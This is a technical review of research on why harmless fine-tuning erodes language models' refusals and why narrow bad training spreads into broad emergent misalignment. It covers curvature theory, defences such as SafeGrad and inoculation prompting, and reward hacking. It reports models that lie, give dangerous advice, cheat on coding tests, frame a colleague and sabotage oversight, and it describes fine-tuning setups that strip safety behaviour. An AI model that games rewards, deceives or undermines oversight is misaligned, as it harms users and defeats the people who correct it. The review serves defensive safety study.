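*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* explains how refusals can erode when the new task's gradient doesn't conflict with them at all. The argument requires three conditions:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Refusals depend strongly on only a few directions in the space of weights. The refusal loss curves steeply along these and hardly at all along the others.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient of the new task has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
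3. **Curvature coupling.** As training moves the weights, the new task's gradient turns, and the turn has a component along the sensitive directions.

Let t be training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If g is the first gradient of the new task and H is the Hessian of its loss, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

When the parameter change is expanded in fine-tuning time t, the first-order term has no component along the directions to which refusal is sensitive, but the second-order term does. The distance moved along those directions therefore grows with t². Near its minimum, the refusal loss grows with the square of that distance, and so with t⁴. If γ is the strength of the coupling that causes this movement, weighted by the curvature of the refusal loss, the loss is at least about γ²t⁴/8.

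A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Suppose the refusal loss is 50y² and the maths loss is −x − 0.5xy, and both weights start at zero. The maths gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x and does not affect the refusal loss. Once x is positive, the gradient's second entry is −0.5x, so maths training also raises y. After time t, x is about t and y is about t²/4, so the refusal loss is about 3.1t⁴, which grows 16-fold each time the training time doubles. It is 0.0003 at t = 0.1, 0.005 at t = 0.2 and 0.08 at t = 0.4.

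Fourth-power growth starts slowly. If the first maths gradient instead had a small component of size 0.05 along y, and there were no coupling, the refusal loss would be about 0.125t². This is four times the coupled loss at t = 0.1 and equal to it at t = 0.2. The fourth-power law therefore fits models that seem stable for a while and then fail quickly. It fits less well with a case the paper cites, in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps.

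The proof assumes that the starting model is perfect at the safety task, giving every safe response exactly the ideal probability, but real chat models comply with some harmful requests before any fine-tuning. An appendix relaxes this assumption, requiring only that the refusal loss rises near the starting point at least as fast as its curvature implies, apart from a small error. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, whereas developers use Adam on noisy batches. Most importantly, it assumes the curvature coupling, which nobody has checked because measuring it in a language model would take too much computation. The paper's claim that damage is inevitable applies only to models and tasks that have this coupling.

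The proof also has a gap at small t. The lower bound on the refusal loss is the t⁴ term minus an error that can be as large as a multiple of t³. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, so the bound can be negative, and therefore uninformative, at the early times the law describes. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic.

The researchers estimated the Fisher matrix on 100 safe responses and found that a few directions held most of the curvature in every type of module, as the low-rank condition requires. They didn't track harmfulness during training, so they have no evidence for the fourth-power growth that the theory predicts.

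### The overlap score

The paper also proposes a measure of risk, the overlap score. It takes the change in each weight matrix after fine-tuning, ΔW, compresses it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, and computes

ΔWᵀ F ΔW

where F is the Fisher matrix of the original model on safe responses, compressed in the same way. The score is high when fine-tuning has moved the weights along directions that matter for safety. It estimates the refusal loss from the curvature term alone, and doesn't involve the fourth-power law.

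The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. When all weights could change, the harmful dataset and two sets of deliberately bad advice had similar overlap scores, well above those for dialogue summaries, maths and random Alpaca examples. But the score didn't clearly separate the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected from the benign datasets, even though those examples did about as much damage as the bad advice. Developers most need a warning about such data because it looks ordinary. The score also placed maths among the benign datasets, although fine-tuning on maths had raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

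With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness for either model. The paper suggests that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, so the original model's Fisher matrix no longer describes them well. This is a serious limitation because many companies fine-tune with LoRA.

The score's formula needs ΔW, which exists only after training has finished, although the paper presents the score as a way to assess risk before any safety failure appears, using only the fine-tuning data and the Fisher matrix. By then a developer could give the model a few hundred harmful requests and count the refusals, so the score saves only that test. The score could predict risk earlier if a developer could estimate ΔW from a few early training steps, but curvature coupling would make those steps misleading, since on this theory the movement toward sensitive directions comes later.

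### Refusals that no longer control the reply

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harmful requests but damages the step that turns this recognition into a refusal. They call this step routing and locate it in the model's last layers.

Part of the evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, estimated one weight matrix at a time. On the original Llama, the steepest direction held 49% of the curvature measured for refusals, compared with 27% for a set of science questions. Extra safety training then reduced the steepest curvature about a hundredfold across most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it rose again in the final layers, by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the last layer. In a model trained on the science questions, the steepest curvature in the same matrix rose by a factor of only 1.2.

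Some of these changes may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. The estimate uses squared gradients of the refusal's log-probability, which shrink as the model becomes more confident in refusing. For a single word with probability p, the squared gradient at the output is proportional to (1 − p)², so it falls a hundredfold when p rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Safety training would therefore lower the measured curvature just by making refusals more likely, and losing the refusals would raise it again. This doesn't explain why the curvature rose in the last layers while it kept falling in the middle ones, so the location of the change is better evidence than its size.

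The researchers also examined how the model's preference between refusing and complying develops from layer to layer. They used a logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and computes a score for each possible next word. In the safety-trained model, the scores for refusal words overtook those for compliance words in the late layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher.

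In a patching experiment, they gave the safety-trained and fine-tuned models the same harmful request, then copied the safety-trained model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, at the position where the reply starts. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance words. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safety-trained one, flipped the margin in favor of compliance words.

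This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activations and converts them into word scores. A patch at that point overwrites the result of every earlier layer, so it would restore nearly all of the margin regardless of where the damage occurred. Patches at earlier layers are more informative because later layers still process them. Their effect grew gradually with depth, which suggests that the difference between the two models builds up over many layers.

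The recovery experiments are better evidence that some of the safety training survives. Ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0% in models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000 harmless examples. Hetherington and Seidenberg saw similarly quick relearning in small networks that had seemed to forget everything. Llama's MMLU score didn't recover alongside its refusals. In the version with about 10,000 extra refusals, it was 27.6% before the 50 safety examples and 28.1% after.

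Two checks would make this more convincing. The first is whether a model that never had safety training also learns to refuse from ten examples. If it does, quick recovery is weak evidence that the damaged model had kept any of its safety training. The second is whether the model also refuses harmless requests. Such over-refusal could explain the 0%, and the general tests in these experiments wouldn't detect it because they were all multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions.

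Guo and colleagues also started each reply with a fixed apology, without changing any weights. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with about 10,000 extra refusals, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. A refusal naturally follows an apology in any text, so part of this effect may be unrelated to safety training.

The routing account helps explain why refusals seem more fragile than knowledge. The first words of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses, and the model makes this same choice for every harmful request. A modest increase in the scores of compliant opening words can therefore reverse thousands of refusals, while an equal shift in the scores for one factual answer changes only that answer.

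### LoRA, flat solutions and optimizer settings

If steep curvature makes refusals fragile, training that limits movement along steep directions should protect them. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary full fine-tuning with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). ASAM computes the gradient after shifting the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, which favors flatter regions. The table gives attack success rates after 100 and then 5,000 Alpaca examples.

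| Model | Full fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 75.4%, 71.2% | 63.3%, 68.5% | 2.4%, 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 85.7%, 74.8% | 77.6%, 67.3% | 24.5%, 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra | 59.6%, 67.6% | 42.1%, 49.4% | 11.0%, 31.2% |
| Qwen, original | 63.6%, 57.9% | 32.7%, 60.3% | 4.5%, 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 72.4%, 69.4% | 18.7%, 52.1% | 0.1%, 21.2% |
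| Qwen, about 10,000 extra | 67.5%, 57.6% | 24.5%, 34.2% | 2.5%, 16.7% |

LoRA protected every model at 100 examples, but its protection faded with more data. ASAM helped Qwen much more than Llama. The runs also differed in learning rate and batch size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low-rank updates or flat regions of the loss. Training on 5,000 examples took 50 times as many steps as training on 100, so the longer training may have weakened LoRA's protection as much as the larger dataset did.

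The LoRA runs give the clearest evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. After 5,000 examples, the original Llama's attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. Under full fine-tuning, both refusals and MMLU performance collapsed.

Kim and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of safety to aggressive optimizer settings. Guo and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since the runs that destroyed refusals fastest also damaged general knowledge. The loss of refusals after 100 examples may therefore be due more to overly aggressive training than to the Alpaca data. Optimizer settings can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gentler LoRA runs still eroded refusals given enough data.

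### Safety data that resembles the later task

Hsiung and colleagues studied the earlier data that taught the model to refuse. They trained Llama-2-7B, a base model without safety training, on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. For each later task, they chose the safety examples whose activations were most similar to that task's data, the least similar, or a random set. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on summaries of chat conversations. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that drew harmful answers afterwards.

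| Later task | Number of safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| Summaries | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Summaries | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |

Refusals lasted best when the safety data was least similar to the later fine-tuning data, by 3 to 7 points in all four comparisons. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on a narrow range of text overfits to that text, so later training on similar text undoes it more easily. Another possible reason is that gradients are products of activations and errors, so similar activations make later updates overlap more with what the model learned about refusing. Either way, similarity should matter, although theories of forgetting disagree about whether it helps or hurts.

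The effect is small and uncertain. The rates are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests about 300 test requests. With that many requests, a gap of 5 points would be little more than one standard error. The random set did worse than the most similar set in one of the four comparisons. The largest gap Hsiung and colleagues report is about 10 points, and it appeared only when they also mixed safety examples into the later training.

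The amount of safety data mattered more. With no safety examples, the rate was about 55% after either task. With all 7,700 or so, it was 32.3% after Alpaca and 29.7% after the summaries. A company that builds a general-purpose model can't know which tasks its customers will train on, so adding more safety data is easier than choosing safety data unlike those tasks.

### Projection during a customer's fine-tuning

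A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can keep some safety examples and use them at every training step. Yi and colleagues' method, SafeGrad, computes one gradient on the customer's batch and another on a batch of safety examples. The safety loss measures how far the model's predictions on the safety examples have drifted from the original model's. If the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad applies PCGrad's projection only to the customer's gradient. It then adds the two gradients.

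Recomputing the safety gradient at each step also answers much of the curvature theory's objection to projection. In the two-weight example, the first maths gradient does not conflict with safety, so a single check at the start would miss the later conflict. But the refusal gradient is (0, 100y), and its dot product with the maths gradient is negative as soon as x and y are both positive. A projection at the next step would stop y from growing. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* accepts that projections could work if they track the sensitive directions as these change.

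Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model from Google, using sets of 1,000 training examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful and the rest came from a harmless task. When that task was classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, the model gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful requests after plain supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after SafeGrad, averaged over the different shares of harmful data. Its accuracy on the reviews was 94.3% with plain fine-tuning and 93.7% with SafeGrad. Simply mixing the safety examples into the customer's data led to 3.1% unsafe answers when 5% of the data was harmful, but 37.5% when 25% was.

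It isn't clear how much of SafeGrad's effect comes from the projection. At a cosine of −0.05, the value for data that is one-quarter harmful, a combined step harms refusals only if the customer's gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. That can easily happen early, when the safety gradient is close to zero. But SafeGrad also gives the two gradients equal weight, whereas mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 others gives safety about a tenth of the total. The heavier weight on safety would also help.

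SafeGrad's results also depended heavily on the choice of safety loss. At 20% harmful data, it gave 11.7% unsafe answers with an ordinary loss on refusals and 4.4% with a loss that penalizes drift from the original model, compared with 32.7% for simple mixing. With only ten safety examples, the rates were 31.5% for the ordinary loss and 4.6% for the drift penalty. The drift penalty requires running the original model alongside the new one, and the full method used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as plain SFT.

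None of these tests used purely harmless data, for which Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02. With so little conflict, the projection would have little to remove, and SafeGrad would amount to replaying safety examples with a penalty on drift. Alssum and colleagues used a version of that approach without any projection, and it preserved refusals during maths training.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, found much more conflict on a harmless task. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on movie reviews together with a safety objective, the two gradients had a negative dot product in a large fraction of the steps. The two findings are compatible, since a cosine that averages 0.02 can still be negative in many steps. The safety objectives also differ. Yi and colleagues train the model to keep behaving as it already does, while NeuronGuard trains it to refuse even with the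 neurons most associated with harmful requests switched off. The model can't do this before training, so the safety gradient is large and competes with the task from the start.

When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random and projects it away from the other. Without this step, accuracy on the reviews was 59%, compared with 92% for the full method and 93% for fine-tuning without any defense. Projecting both gradients at every conflict gave 66%. The projection mainly protected the customer's task from the safety training. It also helped safety somewhat, lowering attack success rates on several kinds of manipulated prompt from 10–15% to about 1%.

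Those tests measured resistance to deliberate attacks, so they don't show how many refusals the model would have lost from fine-tuning on the movie reviews alone. Gao and colleagues also didn't report whether a smaller weight on the safety objective would have restored accuracy without projection. In the joint-training comparisons, well-chosen weights usually performed as well as gradient surgery.

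## Why does training on one narrow behavior spread to others?

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover. Researchers call this second effect emergent misalignment, and it is the best-studied case of narrow training spreading to other behaviors in language models.

### Insecure code and its controls

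Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

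The measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored low on alignment and reasonably high on coherence, which excluded garbled text.

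Two control datasets helped to locate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Whether a behavior spreads must therefore depend on more than the content of the answers, since the second dataset contained the same answers that had caused the spread.

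Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the data from the teaching control and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they added a note saying that the user was preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The same note had almost no effect on a model trained on secure code, and little on GPT-4o trained on the teaching data. For GPT-4.1, then, the teaching requests had confined the misalignment to similar prompts instead of preventing it.

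Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and maths, made it broadly misaligned, so the effect isn't limited to code. Advice with subtle errors did slightly more damage than obviously absurd advice. The effect also appeared under RL, when a grader rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that the broad behavior is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

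The size of the effect varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it on GPT-4o, where the largest rise was 23.1 points on a test of deception, but cites a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models, and alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four.

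Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the widest controlled comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning eight open models on 13 narrow datasets, 12 of which had a harmless version with the same prompts. They excluded test prompts on the same subject as the training data. The harmless versions caused almost no misalignment. Some models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate misbehaved in quite different ways, so the single percentage that most studies report doesn't always show which behaviors have spread.

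### Why the general solution is easier to reach

A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning only to write insecure code, or by learning to behave badly in general, which would include writing insecure code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability (summarized in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). An efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change in the weights, and a stable one keeps its low loss when the weights are disturbed.

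A model with three weights shows why gradient descent would favor the general solution. Let the tendency to behave badly be 3s + a on coding requests and 3s + b on health questions. The shared weight s has three times as much effect per unit as a or b. All three weights start at zero, and training on insecure code pushes 3s + a toward 1. Each gradient step changes s three times as much as a, so training ends at s = 0.3 and a = 0.1. The tendency on health questions is now 0.9, although the training data contained no health questions.

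| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | s = 0.3, a = 0.1 | s = 0, a = 1 |
| Length of the weight change | 0.32 | 1 |
| Tendency on health questions | 0.9 | 0 |
| Loss after moving only 0.32 in that direction | 0 | 0.23 |
| Loss after the worst disturbance a tenth as long as the weight change | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The loss here is half the squared error on coding requests. The behavior spreads this much because the shared weight s has a strong effect. If s had the same effect per unit as a, the tendency on health questions would be 0.5 instead of 0.9. Nadaf's measurements on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fit a strong shared direction. Three published models, each misaligned by training on a different kind of bad advice, had changed along some of the same weight directions, and the curvature of a behavioral loss was about seven times as high along these directions as along random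 ones.

Gradient descent doesn't reach the narrow solution on its own, so researchers who want it for comparison have to change the training. One way is to penalize changes in the model's behavior elsewhere. In the example, a penalty on the health tendency brings it back to zero, but partly by making b negative, which cancels the shared weight. The tendency on a third subject, which the penalty doesn't cover, is still 0.47. When the penalty covers ten subjects, that tendency drops to 0.09. A penalty therefore has to cover many subjects before the model learns something close to the narrow solution.

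Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used a penalty of this type to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of a reference persona during fine-tuning. In an RL experiment where models learned to cheat on coding tasks, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt they tried, and the models kept their gains in accuracy.

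Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules that raised and lowered the learning rate, hoping that some would make the misalignment spread less. None produced clearly better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. In most runs, broad misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

### Shared features and shared attention heads

The weight s corresponds to something in real language models only if they contain a shared component that training can easily adjust. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features and covered the middle layer of GPT-4o. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, added each one to the original model's activations,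 and kept the ten that changed its behavior most.

The strongest feature responded to pretraining text that quoted morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Several other features related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues call these persona features. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers lowers the loss by strengthening the characters who would give such answers. The model then also shows those characters' other behavior.

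Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the shared component has to change for misalignment to spread. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences lay along much the same few directions in four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random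 directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad data raised its rate of misaligned answers to 45.4%.

But the fine-tuned model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on. The experiment therefore shows that both the narrow and broad behavior depended on these directions, but not that anyone can block the broad behavior and keep the narrow one.

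In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir asked whether misaligned models also share attention heads. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output moved the original model's activations toward a misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three copies. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after they replaced the outputs of five heads with those of the original model.

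| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The evidence is narrow because all three copies came from one small model, with one random seed each, and the rates in the table rest on nine test prompts. Replacing heads helped the medical copy least, even though that copy had written all the example answers used to find the heads. After the replacement, between 11% and 23% of answers were still misaligned, so other parts of the model must contribute. A head's output also depends on every layer before it, so the result doesn't show which weights the fine-tuning changed.

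### Spread or erosion?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes the earlier alignment training, so the pretrained model's behavior returns and nothing new emerges. He compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before alignment training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. In one example, the pretrained and insecure-code models gave similarly high probabilities to an answer in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous people, and the aligned model gave that answer a much lower probability.

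Other results fit the erosion account less well. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained and misaligned models question by question and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between their scores. Erosion alone also doesn't easily explain the matched controls, since secure code is just as unlike safety training as insecure code. Erosion may still add to the effect, because the models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment.

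### Spread from harmless data

If fine-tuning strengthens whichever character best explains the examples, even harmless examples could cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and books, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned on unrelated questions, while training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

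Training a model to be warmer can also make it less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the model's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on these conversations and tested them on facts, common myths, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a false belief.

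Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on general knowledge and maths, except for one drop in Llama-8B, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. Training two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style left their error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher. Using the system prompt to ask a model to be warm, with no training, also raised errors, though less consistently.

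A single change in the model could explain this pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften or hide the truth to protect a relationship, so text by warm speakers probably contains more agreement with mistaken claims. Training on warm replies may move the model toward this kind of speaker, which would also make it more likely to agree with mistaken claims. This is a guess, because their experiments didn't examine the models' activations.

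Intended spread could work the same way. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse political requests, it also learned to refuse many other kinds of harmful request, and many safe ones. The training rule in the three-weight example is the same for good and bad behavior, so a small change to shared weights would spread refusals to new subjects just as readily.

### Reversing the spread

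The shared weight also suggests that the damage should be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, misaligned answers had almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

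The example reproduces this difference. When s starts at 0.3 and a at 0.1, training the health tendency back to zero moves s to 0.03 and b to −0.09. The tendency on a third subject falls from 0.9 to 0.09, but the tendency on code falls only from 1 to 0.19 because training on health data doesn't change a.

Two later papers qualify the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models recovered almost immediately after a few good examples, but traced most of the recovery to a difference in response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could move models repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good chat, which brought misalignment close to zero on the usual questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the misalignment rate was 0.41%, compared with zero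 for a model never trained on insecure code.

Mixing good and bad data in one run hid the problem more thoroughly from standard tests. When a fifth of the data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the Python-string prompt was used. The chat data had corrected the shared change only on prompts that didn't resemble the code data.

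### From cheating on tests to broader misbehavior

The experiments so far used deliberately bad training data. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid showed that the spread can also start from reward hacking. They told models how to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or by training on invented documents, and then ran RL on tasks where the tricks worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

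Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the tricks but asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. The resulting misalignment was inconsistent. Among models that had learned the tricks only from documents, the highest misalignment score, averaged over six tests, was 12.8%. Most of that score came from one test in which the model can frame a colleague, where its rate was 65%. The same model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where cheating was impossible. Wang and colleagues likewise found that reward hacking on real coding problems increased deception and sabotage of oversight but left their main misalignment score at zero.

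A shared change that is easy to learn can explain both why narrow training spreads and why it spreads unevenly. Cheating earns reward on many tasks, so a general disregard for what the user wants would raise the reward on all of them. But a model could instead learn a few narrow tricks for particular test setups. Which solution RL finds probably depends on how varied the tasks are and on whether cheating is already linked to other bad behavior in the model. Golechha and colleagues suspect that memorized tricks may lead to less spread, but they haven't tested this directly.

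### Asking for the bad behavior during training

If a behavior spreads because training changes the model in a way that explains the data, then giving the model another explanation should reduce the spread. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removing the instruction after training. Tan and colleagues first tried it on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English and still often used capitals.

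Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment (insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes) sharply reduced misalignment in each case, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. A prompt about code that didn't mention mistakes gave no protection, although it closely resembled one that worked, so the wording has to describe the behavior.

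In the three-weight example, suppose the prompt already raises the tendency on coding requests to 0.9. This leaves an error of only 0.1 for training to correct, and the update shrinks in proportion, so s ends at 0.03 instead of 0.3. The tendency on health questions without the prompt is then 0.09 instead of 0.9. This fits a finding from a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), that prompts that elicit the behavior more strongly before training leave less of it afterwards.

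The example also predicts that a model would write insecure code less often once the prompt is gone, but Tan and colleagues did not find this. They suggest that their general prompt targeted the malice, so the model still learned the coding habit. In the example's terms, the prompt replaces the change in s, but training still has to change a.

The teaching control probably works in the same way, since insecure code is unsurprising when the user asks for it. The instruction that Anthropic used in RL, which greatly reduced the spread, may also work this way. It told the model that cheating was allowed, so cheating was no longer a sign of disobedience.

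Inoculation leaves some of the behavior in the model, and the training prompt can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, after which it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When they trained it with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the model almost never gave that name without the prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time with it. Other prompts about roleplay, including one with the opposite meaning, also brought the behavior back at substantial rates.

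A behavior trained under one prompt seems to spread more to other prompts when the training prompt is ordinary. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under 15 different system prompts. The habit spread widely after training under "You are a helpful assistant" and stayed more confined after training under some unusual personas. They propose that a default persona influences the model under every prompt, and that training changes this persona when the training prompt resembles it.

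To test this, they first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it does with no system prompt. They then trained it to flatter users under the playful prompt, and measured how much more often it did so under that prompt than under others on average. The first stage cut this difference from 26.0 to 5.6 points, so the flattery was much less tied to the playful prompt.

### Where the gradient account falls short

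According to the gradient account, a single training step can spread a behavior because it also affects other texts with similar activations and errors. If a model uses similar activations to represent a careless speaker in code and in medicine, a step that makes security holes more likely will also make dangerous medical advice more likely.

Nadaf measured this at the first step of fine-tuning, using the change in preference for misaligned over aligned answers to unrelated questions. In 69% of the question groups, a step on insecure code moved that preference further toward misaligned answers than a step on the same code requested for teaching. The difference was small, about 7% of the movement the two steps shared.

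Giordani reports a sharper contrast, with gradients for the two kinds of request often at right angles or opposed. But he subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them. If that average covers both groups, subtracting it removes what the groups have in common and makes a modest difference look like opposition.

Comparisons between datasets fit the account less well. The cosine between the first training step and the direction of misalignment was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary chat and 0.032 for insecure code with the link between requests and answers scrambled. A first-order prediction would rank ordinary chat as more dangerous than insecure code. Yet when Nadaf trained on a mixture of bad data from four subjects, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% for a harmless mixture of the same size. A positive dot product with misaligned answers may partly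 reflect a general effect of training on any real text, and it doesn't predict which features of the data will dominate after hundreds of steps.

Removing a direction from the gradient also did much less than removing it from the activations. When Nadaf stopped two sets of weight matrices from updating along the persona directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Many different weight changes can produce the same change in activations, so blocking some of them may have little effect. However, the two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison isn't exact.

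Computing the dot product also requires a loss for the other behavior, so a developer has to know which behavior to look for. A developer training a model to write insecure code would not have thought to measure praise for Nazis. The gradient shows which shared direction lowers the loss, but it can't explain why the model associates insecure code with contempt for people. That association presumably comes from pretraining. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported the competing explanations with different models, data and training setups, so no one has yet been able to test them against each other.

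## Which measurements predict spread or erosion before training?

A developer can always find out what a dataset does to a model by training on it and testing the result, but this is slow and expensive for a large model, and the developer discovers any misbehavior only after training has caused it. A forecast has to use only the dataset and the starting model. Several published predictors don't meet that standard, either because they need the fine-tuned weights or because the researchers chose a setting after seeing the results of training.

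### Task affinity

The earliest work on this problem was about which tasks to train together. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley and colleagues (2020) trained networks on different combinations of image tasks, then looked for the set of networks that performed best within a fixed computing budget. The number of possible groups grows from 31 for five tasks to 1,023 for ten, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

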